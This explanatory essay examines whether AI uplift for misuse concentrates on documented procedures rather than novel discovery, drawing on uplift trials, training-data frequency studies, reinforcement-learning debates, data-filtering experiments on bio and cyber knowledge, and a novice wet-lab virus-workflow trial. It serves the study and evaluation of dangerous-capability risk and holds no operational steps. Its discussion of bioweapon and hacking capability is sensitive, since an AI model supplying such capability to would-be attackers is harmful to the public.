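# Does AI uplift concentrate on well-documented procedures rather than novel discovery?

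## What uplift is and what the hypothesis predicts

In AI safety, uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with a baseline, usually the internet alone. The term comes up most often in assessments of misuse, where the worry is that a language model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Many of these assessments assume that because language models learn from text, they should be most useful for tasks that many people have already described in writing, and much less useful for discoveries that nobody has made yet. Companies' risk thresholds also separate known threats from novel ones.

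If the assumption is right, the main danger is that more people will be able to do harm that specialists already know how to do. Otherwise, defenders also have to prepare for attacks that nobody has seen before.

### Measuring uplift

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and ordinary software already available. A model that recites a bread recipe, for example, adds little for someone who already owns cookbooks.

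Researchers usually express uplift with two numbers, the risk ratio and the difference in success rates. Suppose 100 novices, meaning people with little or no training in the field tested, each try to bake a sourdough loaf. Of the 50 who have only the internet, 20 succeed (40%). Of the 50 who also have a chatbot, 30 succeed (60%). The risk ratio is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it, here 60/40 = 1.5, where 1 would mean no effect. The difference is 20 percentage points. If the same two groups then try croissants, and one person succeeds without the chatbot and three succeed with it, the risk ratio doubles to 3 but the difference shrinks to 4 points. If 1,000 people tried each task, the chatbot would produce 200 extra sourdough bakers but only 40 extra croissant bakers.

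The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the starting rate, so experts who already succeed 80% of the time cannot show a ratio above 1.25. Comparing novices with experts by ratio alone is therefore biased towards finding more uplift for novices. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as infinite uplift and as a warning that the model has made a new capability possible. But a small trial can record no successes by chance. If one novice in fifty can manage a task without AI, a group of fifty will have no successes more than a third of the time.

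Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. On one basic task, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a risk ratio of 1.25 and a difference of about 13.5 percentage points. On the full workflow, 5.2% succeeded with the models and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). That interval is consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

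The name "uplift" is slightly misleading, because the ratio can be below 1. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people with experience of running such trials, call it a misnomer because some studies find that AI does not improve performance. Organisations also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison.

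The comparison group is also getting harder to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines now contain AI, and that participants may use a chatbot at home after the session. Both would reduce measured uplift without making the model less helpful.

Researchers also disagree about how much precision to ask for. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold gain. By contrast, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol on volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies and that a detailed description of how AI changes people's behaviour is worth more. Such descriptions help explain why people get stuck,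 but testing whether uplift is smaller for one kind of task than another requires quantitative measurements.

### Why a model's own score is a different thing

A model's performance on its own can be a poor guide to how much it helps people. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to three models released in 2024. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

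The transcripts explain part of the gap. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Newer models may be better at getting users to supply missing information, so the gap may be smaller with them.

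Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition matters more now that models can act on a computer by themselves, as agents. If an agent can finish the whole job, its score is close to what a novice could achieve by handing the job over. But an AI-alone score can be a very poor measure of uplift for work that people must do with their own hands.

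### Four grades of novelty

The hypothesis contrasts documented procedures with novel discoveries, but a lot of ordinary work lies in between, so it helps to split the range into four grades.

| Grade | Baking | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a published procedure | Making a loaf from a standard recipe | Running the code that accompanies a paper | Working through a textbook proof |
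| Adapting it to a new case | Adjusting the recipe for a kitchen at high altitude | Moving a program to another operating system | Proving a standard inequality for a slightly different function |
| Combining published ideas | Using a bread-maker's fermentation method in a cake | Joining a known compression method to a known database design | Applying a theorem from one field to an open problem in another |
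| Finding something new | Raising dough in a way no baker has described | Writing an algorithm that rests on an unpublished idea | Inventing a kind of argument that settles an open problem |

A documented procedure is a task whose steps someone has published, often in many versions. A novel discovery is a result, design or flaw that nobody had published when the model was trained. A discovery can be novel even if the method behind it is not entirely new. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, and Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, grades the methods behind 38 of the 372 problem families as new, new combination, incremental or unclear. Xie grades the central device in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous question about the limits of computation, as new, and the method for one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry,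 as a new combination. Both results are novel discoveries, because nobody had published either before. Xie also finds that established methods recur in new settings, such as a 1983 theorem about one kind of function used in a problem about infinite groups.

The distinction between a new result and a new method matters because the hypothesis could never be disproved if every AI discovery were redescribed as a clever combination of published ideas. Much human research would not count as novel by that standard either. A fairer criterion is whether anyone had already published the result, and the novelty of the method is a separate question.

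Even that criterion is hard to apply. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) considers the rule that a theorem is new if it is missing from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. This rule counts trivial statements as new, along with known results that mathematicians have published only in ordinary papers. Xie's grades are similarly provisional, since "new" means that a limited literature search, done largely by AI, found no precedent.

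Discovery also has degrees. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) distinguishes searching within concepts people have supplied from creating new ones, and both from setting one's own standard of success. A system can settle a well-posed conjecture without the further ability to choose a worthwhile question, because it has been given both the question and the test.

### The strong and weak forms

The strong form of the hypothesis is that uplift exists only where documentation is abundant, so the risk ratio is above 1 for well-documented tasks and equal to 1 for all others. The weak form is that the risk ratio falls as documentation becomes scarcer, but it may stay above 1 even for the least documented tasks. A single solid case of uplift on an unpublished problem would refute the strong form. The weak form is much harder to refute because it concerns a trend, and a fair test needs tasks that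 differ in little besides documentation.

For novices, the strong form predicts gains in repeating published procedures but none in adaptation, combination, or discovery. The weak form predicts the largest gains in repetition, smaller ones in adaptation and combination, and the smallest in discovery.

The strong form predicts that experts gain almost nothing in their own field except some saved time, because they already know its standard procedures, though they could still benefit in a neighbouring field whose literature they have not read. The weak form allows them modest gains in adaptation and combination, and perhaps small ones in discovery. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that people with some expertise may gain more than novices, because AI can help with the particular obstacles that hold them back. If so, a trial of complete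 beginners could miss the people for whom uplift is largest. The post proposes having each expert do matched tasks with and without AI, since experts differ too much from one another for a simple comparison of groups.

Both forms of the hypothesis tend to overlook that the comparison group can read the documentation too. A task with many good tutorials online is easy to learn about without AI, so abundant documentation raises success rates both with and without AI, but not obviously the ratio between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the advantage to speed and context, because models let novices find weapons information that is already on the internet and relate it to their situation faster than searching does. If so, uplift might well be greatest for information that is public but scattered, and lower both for what any search turns up and for what nobody has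 written down, a pattern that neither form of the hypothesis predicts.

### Three rival explanations

Even if trials showed large uplift on familiar tasks and little on unfamiliar ones, documentation would be only one possible reason, because well-documented tasks tend to have other things in common.

Verifiability is how easily and quickly someone can check an attempted answer. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the examples of a sudoku, which takes longer to solve than to check, and a new diet, which is quick to propose but takes years to test. He argues that the more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train AI to do it. In his view, training works best when people agree on what counts as a good answer and when checks take seconds, can run on many answers at once, track quality closely, and can rank one answer above another.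 Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, gives the same reason for the "jagged" profile of current models, which improve quickly in mathematics and code but lag in work that needs strategy or common sense.

Programming is extensively documented and its results are easy to check, so AI's success there supports both explanations equally. An unsolved mathematics problem can distinguish them because its answer is undocumented but a formal proof would be easy to check. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that a small program can check such a proof, while judging whether a theory is illuminating takes an expert. The documentation explanation predicts that AI will help little with the proof, and the verifiability explanation predicts that it will help a lot. Tasks can be hard to verify for different reasons, however, and a commenter on *9 kinds of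 hard to verify tasks* expects AI to take over those that are merely expensive to check much sooner than the rest.

Laboratory plans, for example, are hard to verify even on paper. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a test by the UK's AI Safety Institute in which models wrote instructions for genetically modifying petunias and other models graded them. When human experts reviewed a small sample of the passing answers, they marked down more than 70% of them, mostly because the automated graders had applied one requirement too leniently.

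Another explanation is that uplift concentrates on digital rather than physical work. A program that crashes produces an error message at once, and a model can read it and try again. In a wet lab, where people work hands-on with biological or chemical material, someone has to prepare the next attempt and wait. Wei attributes AI's faster progress in the digital world to faster iteration. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), five participants tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers from the published code, and they finished faster and recovered better from obstacles with AI agents. The task was both documented and digital, and a study of five people can't show which property was responsible for the uplift. A comparison with an equally well-documented task in a wet lab would be more informative.

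The remaining rival explanation is tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put in writing. For example, a recipe's instruction to knead dough until it is smooth gives little help to someone who has never felt smooth dough. The sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists who were trying to build a new type of laser. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he recalls that everyone who worked from written articles alone failed. The length of one wire was critical, and a circuit diagram does not show length. People who had visited a working laboratory copied the layout they had seen there.

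In tests of AI, "tacit" knowledge is often knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test with tacit-knowledge questions, which are obscure to anyone outside the field, and troubleshooting questions, which are obscure to anyone who has not tried the procedure. All the models tested scored above 63%, the mark of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. If a question has a written answer, the knowledge it tests can be documented. Models can also help document it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) uses them to turn patterns in experts' decisions into explicit steps for novices. Some knowledge that is tacit now may therefore be documented later, though manual skill will probably take longer.

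### Why a documented task can still be hard

Publishing a procedure does not enable everyone to carry it out, partly because of tacit knowledge and partly because the published account may be incomplete. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and managed only 50. The data needed to calculate the original effect sizes was public for just 4 of the 193. The companion paper, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, lists poor descriptions of methods among the barriers, along with problems that arose during the experiments. The team met these barriers even though it specialized in replication and could write to the original researchers.

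When a procedure has many published versions, the difficulty is choosing among them. Pencharz and colleagues describe an expert choosing according to experience, cost and the equipment available. A novice can follow every step correctly and still have chosen a version that does not suit their equipment. First attempts usually fail, and the novice then has to work out why. Pencharz and colleagues expect this troubleshooting to be a major bottleneck, but their own test of written plans does not measure it because the test involves no trial and error.

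## Training data as an explanation: theory and experiments on models

The hypothesis assumes that language models mostly absorb what their training text repeats. If so, they should be unable to help with tasks that nobody has documented. Experiments support this assumption well for facts but less well for methods, which models can apply to cases they have never seen. Newer models also learn by practising on problems with checkable answers, even when nobody has written down how to solve them.

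### Why next-word prediction favours frequent material

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting text. A training program shows the model part of a document, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word, and training aims to minimize the average penalty.

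Because the penalty is an average over all the text, each piece of knowledge counts in proportion to how often it helps predict the text. Suppose 10,000 documents mention one poet's birthplace and ten mention another's. Knowing the first birthplace lowers the penalty in about a thousand times as many places, so training pushes the parameters towards that fact that much more often. A model with limited capacity will probably learn it well and learn the other badly or not at all. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of examples of one kind of puzzle should do better at it than at an equally simple puzzle that hardly anyone writes about.

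McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, add a less obvious prediction: models should also do better when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which in this case gives

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the question, and ∝ means "is proportional to". On the right, P(question | answer) measures how well the answer fits the question, and P(answer) measures how common the answer is as text in general.

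Suppose a coded message has exactly one correct decoding. A perfect decoder would give every wrong sentence a fit of zero, so how common each sentence was would make no difference. But a model's estimates are imperfect, so some wrong sentences get a fit slightly above zero. If the model gives the correct sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, but the wrong one is 20 times as common in ordinary text, the wrong one scores higher, with 0.1 × 20 = 2 against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

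GPT-4 often made mistakes like the following one. It could decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 is no harder to decode but is more than 100 times rarer online. Given a sentence encoded that way, GPT-4 gave the fluent but wrong answer "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning".

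McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks and unlikely answers are harder for models, not impossible. Their theory therefore supports the weak form of the hypothesis but not the strong form. It also suggests that discoveries should be especially hard, because looking for an unpublished result is usually an uncommon task whose answer appears nowhere in the training text.

### Rare facts and unlikely answers

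Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how models' accuracy on factual questions depends on how often the facts appear in the training data. For trivia questions, such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

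People who answered similar questions with the background text in front of them did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't inherently harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many, but hardly changed it on questions that had few, because the model had rarely known those answers anyway. This is good evidence that the documents caused the difference in accuracy.

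Accuracy on questions about rare facts improved only slowly as models grew. By extrapolation, a BLOOM model would need more than a quintillion parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match people on these questions. Giving the model relevant passages from Wikipedia took far fewer resources and raised accuracy most for the rarest facts. Many current models can search the web, so they may need only one searchable document about a fact, rather than thousands. If so, whether a fact has been published at all matters more than how widely it is documented.

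McCoy and colleagues compared GPT-4's accuracy on pairs of tasks that are equally complicated but differ in how common they are.

| Task | What is more or less common | Accuracy, more common | Accuracy, less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a word game | The version of the task | 42% | 23% |
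| Encoding a simple cipher | The input | 21% | 11% |

How well GPT-4 reversed a list of words depended on whether the result made sense. A person who knew how to reverse a list would do equally well either way, so GPT-4 had not quite learned the general method.

Newer models narrowed some of these gaps. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before it answers. On five tasks where earlier models had often shown large differences between the common and rare versions, o1 did about equally well on both, partly because the tests had become too easy. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that start with the same letter, o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also needed far more reasoning for the rare version of some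 tasks, even when its accuracy was about the same. For example, it scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on those made from the second letters, but the second kind took it longer.

o1 was also still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sentence. In cipher decoding, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. Tests of the hypothesis on an easy benchmark could miss such effects, because a model that has mastered two tasks will score the same on both even if one is much better documented.

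Models have improved greatly since then, so simple ciphers provide little evidence about current ones. But Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that models still fail on uncommon and specialist knowledge, although larger scale has raised their average performance.

### Methods that carry over to new cases

A document that shows how to calculate the slope of a line helps a model with every line, whereas one that gives Dante's birthplace helps with only one question. If models learn methods and not just answers, they may be able to do tasks that are new to them.

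Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the training documents that influenced particular answers. They estimated how much the probability of an answer would change if training gave one document slightly more weight. The exact method, which is to remove a document, retrain the model and compare the two versions, would take far too much computation for millions of documents. The study covered 5 million documents, two models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 80 questions per model. Half the questions were factual, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half required simple mathematics (two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations).

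The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it was in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for those questions tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, with formulas or code. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced other slope questions too, even though the numbers were different. The influential documents for factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next.

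This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a model needs to have seen the particular task. In terms of the four grades of novelty, it suggests that models can adapt a published procedure to a new case. For example, a model could adjust a bread recipe for 2,300 metres even if nobody has written about baking at that exact altitude, as long as enough people have explained how altitude affects dough.

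The study by Ruis and colleagues is much weaker evidence about combination or discovery, because it used school mathematics problems of kinds the models already solved at least 80% of the time. It found methods carrying over from one slope problem to another, not from slope problems to other kinds. Code, however, was unusually influential for all the mathematical tasks, so some documents may teach more widely useful skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports that idea. In its experiments, models trained briefly on abstract, rule-based data before ordinary text learned language, code and mathematics better.

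So "well documented" should describe the method rather than the exact task. This definition makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. Researchers can search for documents that describe a task, but they have no reliable way to list every published method that might transfer to it.

### Practice on checkable tasks

After training a model to predict the next word, developers now train it with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times. The program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and awards 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. Developers need a problem and a way to check the answer, but not a worked solution.

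With this method, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because all its attempts get the same score. If it has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, fewer than 1% of batches of eight attempts will contain a success. One possible remedy is a curriculum, in which the model works up from easier problems to harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can take a model beyond what it could do before.

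Researchers dispute whether ordinary reinforcement learning can do the same. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts, so a large k reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

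The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the untrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses do not explain the untrained models' successes. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school mathematics questions that an untrained model rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

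Yue and colleagues did extend a model's range by training it on a stronger model's worked solutions. This fits the documentation explanation, because those solutions are in effect new documents.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than usual, on tasks that included mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed no matter how many attempts it was given, and the gains tended to be largest where the original was weakest.

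Later work suggests that both sides are partly right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems during training and finds that the model learns to solve some that it could not solve in 256 attempts at the start. It stops being able to solve a larger number, so the total falls and hides the new successes. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that a model's range can shrink at some stages of training and expand at others. The kind of task may matter too. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports new abilities on visual and spatial tasks where the original model had no valid solutions, but accepts that in language tasks the benefit may be mostly efficiency.

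Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build long chains of reasoning that it could not produce before. For example, suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about once in eight attempts, even though it has learned no new steps.

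This probably has limits. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes theoretical work showing that in many cases the original model must already give reasonable probability to the right kind of answer, and it considers it an open question whether models can learn completely new skills. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still described the question as debated. It reviews evidence that reinforcement learning changes only a few decisive words in an answer, and that inserting the trained model's choices at those points gives the original model most of the improvement.

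Whether the older model already had the ability matters less for uplift than one might expect. A person who asks a chatbot only once benefits greatly if its success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 40%. They could have got the solution from the older model by asking it 256 times, but only if they could easily check which answer was right. Building on known steps can also produce new results, as AI's discoveries in mathematics show.

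Reinforcement learning therefore weakens the link between how well a task is documented and how well models perform it, mainly for tasks whose answers are easy to check. Answers in laboratory work are seldom easy to check, so models there probably depend more on what people have written.

### Why uplift may peak at middling documentation

All these experiments measure what models can do, but documentation also helps the people who work without them.

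Consider three invented bicycle repairs. The common one is mending a puncture, for which there are thousands of tutorials. The obscure one is servicing a gear from a manufacturer that closed decades ago, where the information is scattered across scanned manuals and old forum posts. The undocumented one is curing a rattle that nobody has ever described. Suppose that everyone who would succeed with the internet alone also succeeds with AI. Of the others, half succeed whenever the model gives the right advice. If b is the success rate with the internet alone and m is how often the model's advice is right, the success rate with AI is

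b + (1 − b) × m × 0.5

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Repair | Internet alone (b) | Model's advice is right (m) | With AI | Risk ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 90% | 89% | 1.1 | 9 points |
| Obscure | 20% | 60% | 44% | 2.2 | 24 points |
| Undocumented | 2% | 0% | 2% | 1.0 | 0 points |

The model's advice is best on the puncture, which most people can already mend. Its advice on the old gear is less reliable, but many more people need the help. It gives no useful advice on the rattle. By either measure, uplift is therefore greatest for the moderately documented repair, even though the model's own performance falls steadily as documentation becomes scarcer.

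The result is sensitive to the last row. If the model gave the right advice about the rattle just 10% of the time, the success rate would rise from 2% to about 7%. That is only 5 points, but the risk ratio would be about 3.5, the highest of the three. The ratio peaks in the middle only if models are almost useless on undocumented tasks. A little ability on those tasks would reverse the pattern that the weak form of the hypothesis predicts.

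The calculation also assumes that AI never makes anyone worse off, although it did in the medical study by Bean and colleagues.

Some evidence from ordinary work suggests that AI helps most with problems that are neither very common nor very rare. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced ones gained most. Time savings were greatest for moderately rare problems. Workers already knew how to handle the common ones, and the assistant had few examples of the rarest.

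This matches the pattern in the table, but in a different setting. Without the assistant, the workers had their own experience and the company's resources, not the open internet, and the study measured how fast they worked rather than whether they could do the task at all. Even the rarest problems were ones that customers had brought to the company, so the study provides little evidence about discovery. It does show that a trial with only an easy task and a nearly impossible one could miss the tasks where AI helps most.

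### Filtering the training data

Comparing different tasks can't fully separate the effect of documentation from that of other factors, such as how easily answers can be checked. Data filtering, or removing chosen material from a model's training data, is a better test. Developers can train two versions of a model that differ only in whether the data includes documents about some subject, then give both the same questions. The answers are equally easy to check for both versions, so if the filtered one does worse, the missing documents are the likely cause. Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment did this for trivia.

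Two projects tested the effect of removing dangerous material from training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with little effect on general performance. Guessing would have scored 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy.

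Both results support the documentation explanation as it applies to knowledge. The models lacked what they would have learned from the missing text, and their general abilities did not make up for it. But neither project compared people using the filtered models with people using the unfiltered ones, so neither measured uplift.

Hacking ability was harder to remove. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose parameters anyone can download. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi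 K3, solved 33.3%.

The released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3, but its failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. When a model solves nearly every problem, a substantial loss of ability takes only a few points off its score, so a harder test might have shown a larger effect.

The effect may be modest because hacking draws on general programming skill. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security material but kept ordinary coding tasks. A model that understands how software works may work out how to break it with little specialist text, much as Ruis and colleagues' models applied a method to new numbers. Knowledge about biological threats probably has fewer substitutes, since general intelligence won't supply a fact that someone had to establish by experiment.

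However, the comparison doesn't show that documentation is unimportant for hacking. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training added on top, and Maier reports that the filtering applied only to the later stages, so it left in place whatever K3 had already learned about security from its original training data. The experiment therefore compares two models that have both read about hacking, one of which has read more about it and also practised it.

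Moonshot also removed security-related text and the security tasks in reinforcement learning at the same time, so the 9.5 points could come from either. The much larger gap between K3 and K3.1 Pro is no easier to interpret, because the newer model had far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack and that the ability came with broad coding data. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks used to train the version without these removals, though it may describe the released model fairly well.

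The test also covers only one side of the hypothesis. It used recently disclosed flaws, and the model received the source code and a short hint. A high score therefore shows skill at exploiting a flaw that someone else has found, but is little evidence of skill at finding an unknown one. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that the released model matched a leading closed model from June 2026 on three simulated networks. That confirms how capable the model is, but the comparison didn't include an unfiltered version, so it doesn't show what the filtering did.

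A stronger experiment would train two models, one with security material filtered out from the start of training, give both the same amount of reinforcement learning, and test them on known and undiscovered flaws. If documentation mattered mainly for known flaws, the filtered model would do worse than the other on those and nearly as well on the undiscovered ones.

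## Laboratory trials with novices

Experiments on filtered training data measure the knowledge in a model, but not whether a person can use it in a laboratory. Few trials have tested this directly. The largest, by Hong and colleagues, involved 153 novices. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it between June and August 2025. All the tasks were documented procedures, so AI should have helped if the hypothesis is correct.

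### How the Active Site trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory skills involved. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to an AI group and 76 to an internet group.

The internet group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked email, messaging and all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including new ones as they came out. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals were probably not a major obstacle.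 Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

Preventing participants from asking anyone for help makes the results easier to interpret but less realistic. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* points out that someone with a real goal would post questions on forums and email professors. In the trial, only a chatbot could answer a participant's own questions, so it may have been more useful than it would be to someone who can also ask an expert.

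Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks used low-risk material and together modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a procedure and choose what they needed from a stock list that also included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

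Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks: cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), and virus production. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for all five.

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | +4 points |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points |
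| Cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | −2 points |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | +6 points |
| Quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% | +3 points |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points |

The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so.

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture. The difference there narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions after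 random assignment, so the two groups may no longer have been equally able.

The risk ratio was about 1.5 for virus production and 1.25 for cell culture. But the virus production ratio is based on only about 14 successes against 9, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core workflow, so the comparison between the groups is very imprecise. Active Site explains that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each task, and that when this product is only about 6%, one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the risk ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79.

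The trial rules out the large effect that many experts expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who predicted the results before they came out. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If 27% of such novices could succeed with AI, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes only about once in a million trials.

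The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. They mostly underestimated how hard the work is for beginners, since their figures imply a risk ratio of only about 1.3. The superforecasters expected much lower success rates, 8% and 16%, but a higher risk ratio of 2. Perhaps people with years of laboratory experience forget how difficult the work was at first.

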